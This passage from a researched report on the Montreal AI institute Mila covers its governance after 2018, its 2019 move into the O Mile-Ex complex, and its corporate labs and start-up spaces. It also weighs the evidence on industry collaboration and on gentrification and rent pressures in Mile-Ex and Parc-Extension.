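Larochelle, Bengio's former doctoral student, had spent nearly ten years at technology companies, including Google. In 2019 he was one of Mila's industry members and held one of the CIFAR chairs meant to keep researchers in Canada. His return to lead the institute is the kind of outcome supporters of joint posts hoped for, though one career is too little evidence to credit the chairs.

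Pisano was still president and chief executive in October 2026, according to Mila's *News and Announcements*, and Boivin is still chair. Only two of the 12 directors elected in 2018, Boivin and Bouchard, are among the 11 listed in Mila's *Board of Directors*.

The universities' share of board seats has hardly changed. UdeM and McGill still have two officers each, and Polytechnique has one. The Université de Sherbrooke has one, Laval no longer does, and HEC still has none. The heads of research at UdeM and McGill both have seats, as their predecessors did in 2018, which suggests that these seats go with the office. Boivin is now also McGill's chancellor, which gives that university a third connection to the board.

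Mila has also kept its classes of membership. McGill's 2026 announcement of new CIFAR chairs describes AJung Moon as a core academic member and David Meger as an associate member. Meger was already an associate in 2019, so associate membership can evidently last for years without leading to core membership.

Mila now has more than 140 professors, over three times as many as in March 2019. Mila says they are affiliated with the four original institutions, and that it also hosts professors from Laval, Sherbrooke, Concordia University and the École de technologie supérieure, an engineering school in Montreal.

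## The move to rue Saint-Urbain in January 2019

In January 2019 Mila moved off campus into rented space in O Mile-Ex, a converted industrial complex on rue Saint-Urbain. The complex is in Mile-Ex, a small district north of downtown Montreal that some residents prefer to call Marconi-Alexandra.

### Why Mila chose an off-campus site

In the spring of 2018, Mila drew up a plan to bring AI researchers from the four institutions into one building. According to Mila's *Annual Report* (2020), the plan also included space for industry partners, applied AI work and support for new companies. Mila then chose a building in Mile-Ex.

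Mila explained what it wanted to do with the space but not why it left campus. One reason may have been that, at a site away from all four campuses, no institution would be hosting the others. It is unclear whether Mila considered moving to the science campus that UdeM was building nearby, which opened in September 2019.

Two of Mila's new neighbours gave more practical reasons for choosing the area. IVADO moved there in April 2018 because it needed room for laboratories, start-ups and computing equipment, its chief executive, Gilles Savard, told National Observer. He liked the high ceilings and small number of columns. Anne Martel, a co-founder of Element AI, said few other areas had enough space for a fast-growing company. Mila was growing fast too, and had 35 professors by January 2019.

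### The building and the cost of fitting it out

O Mile-Ex consists of two former light industrial buildings at 6650 and 6666 rue Saint-Urbain. *National Observer* describes it as a refurbished clothing factory. *Making A Mark In The Montreal AI Scene*, a page by the leasing agent, Colliers, lists the developer as TGTA and its financial partners as the pension funds of Quebec City and of Montreal's transit agency. They turned the buildings into more than 380,000 square feet of loft offices. No reliable source names the architect.

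Colliers was advising on the purchase of the buildings as early as 2013, four years before Mila incorporated, so the conversion was not undertaken for Mila. Besides Mila and Element AI, the tenants have included the aerospace company Thales, the video game company Behaviour and a subsidiary of Cirque du Soleil.

In July 2018 Mila planned to take two and a half floors. When it opened the premises, Mila (2019) gave their size as more than 90,000 square feet, or about a quarter of the complex. It expected to house 375 of its own members and 125 researchers and experts from partner organisations. That is about 180 square feet per person, including shared areas such as an auditorium and an event hall called the Agora.

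The 375 figure was a forecast, and Mila's later counts are inconsistent. In its annual report, Mila gives a total of 306 researchers at the end of March 2019, but the categories it lists add up to 304. Elsewhere in the report, it writes that the space brought together more than 400 professors and student researchers.

Mila inaugurated the premises on 28 January 2019 with Pierre Fitzgibbon, Quebec's economy minister. Boivin described the new Mila as a research centre focused on innovation in companies, training people to work in them, creating new companies and transferring technology. Fitzgibbon said Quebec had to commercialise its AI research to create more wealth. Bengio also expected the new Mila to speed up AI development in Quebec, but put more weight on socially responsible use and public discussion.

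According to its accounts, Mila had no tangible capital assets in March 2018 and C$9.0 million worth a year later. It had also written off C$0.6 million as depreciation, so it spent about C$9.6 million on equipment and premises that year. The new premises therefore cost at most about C$107 per square foot, and probably less, since capital assets can also include computers.

Mila was fitting out rented space. The C$2.2 million in lease incentives may have been a contribution to the building work, a period of free rent, or both. The published extract does not include the rent or the length of the lease.

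Mila is still in the building in 2026. Its *Contact* page gives the address as 6666 rue Saint-Urbain, suite 200, with a separate entrance to the Agora at 6650. Mila chose the Agora for its first AI policy conference, in 2026.

### The corporate laboratories

Mila set aside about a dozen spaces for corporate laboratories, where partner organisations could rent room for their own research teams. The first tenants began to arrive in late spring 2019:

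- Hydro-Québec, the province's public electricity company
- Imagia, a medical AI company whose founder sat on Mila's board
- QuantumBlack, a data analytics firm owned by the consultancy McKinsey
- Samsung, the South Korean electronics company
- the City of Montreal

Renting a laboratory was different from being a partner. Mila had 19 formal industry partnerships at the end of March 2019 but named only these five first tenants, including a city government. It offered partners better access to students and researchers, association with its name, and the chance to work with its professors or use its applied research team. Tenants were also close by every day, which Mila expected to lead to more meetings and joint work.

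Samsung's laboratory opened in June 2019 with 2,000 square feet of space, and Samsung planned to have about 20 researchers in Montreal within five years, according to Mila. Simon Lacoste-Julien, one of Mila's core members, headed the laboratory, which was to do fundamental research on speech recognition, machine translation and text comprehension.

Lacoste-Julien said that all research there would follow an "open science model", meant to share the benefits with society. Neither Samsung nor Mila appears to have published the contract, so it is unclear whether Samsung could file patents before its researchers published, delay a paper or keep some software private.

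Samsung also had commercial aims. In its announcement, it linked the laboratory to the next generation of on-device AI, and it planned to send research staff from its components business to Montreal. These aims are compatible with open publication, since a company can publish a method and still profit from using it first, but they make the missing terms more important.

By December 2019, Samsung's laboratory within Mila was hiring several permanent scientists. In the job notice, *Multiple Research Scientist Positions at Samsung SAIT AI Lab Montreal, within Mila!*, Lacoste-Julien (2019) described it as an "academic-style" laboratory and promoted its location, naming Facebook's and Microsoft's laboratories among its neighbours.

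### Space for start-ups

Mila ran its main start-up space with the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, the public pension manager. They announced the space, called Espace CDPQ | Axe IA, on 13 December 2018, and the first nine companies moved in for 12 months the following spring. Mila gave them access to its researchers. The Caisse sponsored the programme and provided business advice, training and contacts with investors. Mila's annual report does not specify what rent, if any, the companies paid or whether the Caisse could invest in them.

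Mila had a separate start-up programme for its own students. Mila's *Rapport annuel*, the French version of its annual report, distinguishes the student companies from the Quebec start-ups in the Caisse's space, though one passage in the English version does not clearly separate them. Mila offered the students workspace, advice from professors, access to laboratories and help finding money. Its examples included Korbit AI, which was developing automated tutors, and Lyrebird AI, which made artificial voices.

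### Did sharing a building lead to more collaboration?

Industry co-authorship rose from 14 per cent of papers by Mila's core members to about 30 per cent of roughly 100 papers in the year to March 2019. This seems to be the strongest numerical support for Mila's plan.

The building cannot explain much of this increase. Mila moved in January, so its researchers spent at most three months of the year ending in March 2019 on rue Saint-Urbain, and the first corporate tenants arrived after that year ended. A paper also usually takes months to research, write and get through peer review, so work on most of those published by March must have started before the move.

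Joint appointments are a more likely cause. Five core members had company ties, and any paper one of them wrote with a colleague at that company would have raised the share, wherever their offices were. Samsung had also been working with Montreal researchers since 2014, five years before it rented space from Mila.

Mila does not appear to have published a comparable figure since. A good test would compare joint papers for several years before and after the move, and separate Mila's tenants from companies elsewhere. It would also have to allow for the pandemic, which emptied offices from March 2020, just over a year after the move.

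Some evidence suggests that the building brought people into contact. In spring 2019 Mila held its first internship fair there, where about 50 students met some 20 representatives of partner companies and start-ups. Bengio wrote that the new premises had strengthened ties between the universities' research teams and encouraged work that combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. He was well placed to judge, but he was also the institute's scientific director and was writing soon after the move. The McGill group also kept rooms on its own campus, so the four institutions were never entirely in one building.

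### Rents and displacement nearby

By the time Mila arrived, residents of Mile-Ex were already worried about the technology companies. Frances Foster, an artist who had rented a studio there since 1991, told *National Observer* around late 2018 that the area was being "techwashed" and that others would no longer be able to afford studios. François Croteau, the borough mayor, thought the AI cluster was very good news and said the district had regained all 3,500 jobs it lost when its clothing industry collapsed. Both may be right, since the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones.

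*Productive gentrification in the Mile-Ex neighbourhood of Montreal, Canada* (Sprague and Rantisi, 2019) found that new knowledge-based firms and housing also threatened to displace small manufacturers, and that city policy was helping this to happen. The study drew on interviews, policy documents and field observations. It came out the year Mila moved in, so it mostly describes a change that was already under way.

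The fullest figures come from Parc-Extension, a poorer neighbourhood next to Mile-Ex where more than half the residents are immigrants. For *MIL façons de se faire évincer* (2020), Guay, Vansintjan and colleagues worked with a local tenants' group that recorded 123 requests for help between May 2018 and February 2020, 30 of them in the last three months. The requests came from tenants who had received notice of an eviction, a repossession or major renovations. The group also collected 78 rental advertisements in early 2020. The two-bedroom apartments advertised averaged C$1,488 a month, compared with C$655 for all two-bedroom rentals in the neighbourhood.

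These numbers show that tenants were under strain, but they are a weaker measure of how fast rents rose. Advertised apartments usually cost more than those with long-standing tenants, so the gap of more than C$800 is not an increase over time. The requests for help leave out tenants who never contacted the group, and they could have risen partly because the group became better known.

Guay and colleagues blame UdeM's new science campus, Campus MIL, at the southern edge of Parc-Extension. (Its name is unrelated to Mila's.) In 34 of the 78 advertisements, landlords mentioned that the campus was close or asked for student tenants. In a larger set of 665, asking rents averaged about C$100 a month more when the advertisement mentioned the university. That comparison combines apartments of all sizes, so it does not prove that the campus caused the difference, but the advertisements do show that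 landlords were using the campus to attract tenants.

Other studies identify much the same causes. Jolivet and Reiser, in *La gentrification par projet*, argue that the university and the city together sped up gentrification in Parc-Extension, and they name Mila only as one of the organisations in the Mile-Ex AI hub. A thesis by Vu (2025) also concludes that the campus accelerated gentrification. In a joint statement published as Homeless Hub's *Homelessness, Hardship and Public Action in Gentrifying Areas* (2019), academics and community groups criticised the campus at length and mentioned the AI hub only in a footnote. Baumann, Renzi and colleagues (2025), in *Contested data*, look for indirect effects of AI innovation policy in Parc-Extension, but they study the flow of data about the neighbourhood, not the effect of any one employer.

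Some evidence also contradicts the assumption that gentrification pushes people out. Beauregard (2024), in *Gentrification, displacement, and income trajectory of incumbents*, followed workers through Canadian tax files as their neighbourhoods gentrified and found no evidence of displacement, even among poorer households. This result is national, and Parc-Extension could be an exception because so many of its residents are recent immigrants or have insecure housing.

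No known study isolates Mila's effect on rents. Its direct effect was probably small, since it planned for about 500 people, while the campus expected an estimated 10,000 students and Element AI alone had moved 450 employees into the area. Its indirect effect is harder to judge. Mila wrote in its annual report that announcing its address had led other AI organisations to move into the building or nearby. If so, Mila shares some responsibility for their effect on the neighbourhood. But IVADO was there before Mila, and Martel said Element AI chose its location mainly because of the lack of space elsewhere.

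Mila does not appear to have responded publicly to the residents' concerns. UdeM did respond to criticism of its campus, with a spokesperson telling the student newspaper The Link, in *Parc-Extension Struggles to Keep Its Identity Amidst Major Changes*, that the project would revitalise an entire neighbourhood. Croteau pointed to a zoning freeze in Mile-Ex that had prevented owners from converting apartments and industrial buildings into condominiums since 2013. He also promised affordable and social housing nearby, though the district itself had none at the time.

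The city has struggled to keep such promises. In 2013 it agreed to a target of 225 social housing units for an area that included Mile-Ex and the edge of Parc-Extension. By November 2019 only 54 existed, according to a tenants' group employee whom Jolivet and Reiser interviewed. A borough planner told them the city could not compete with private developers for land. It had offered C$4.25 million for a former bakery in Parc-Extension, where it wanted to build 125 social housing units, but a developer outbid it and planned luxury apartments with a view of the new campus.
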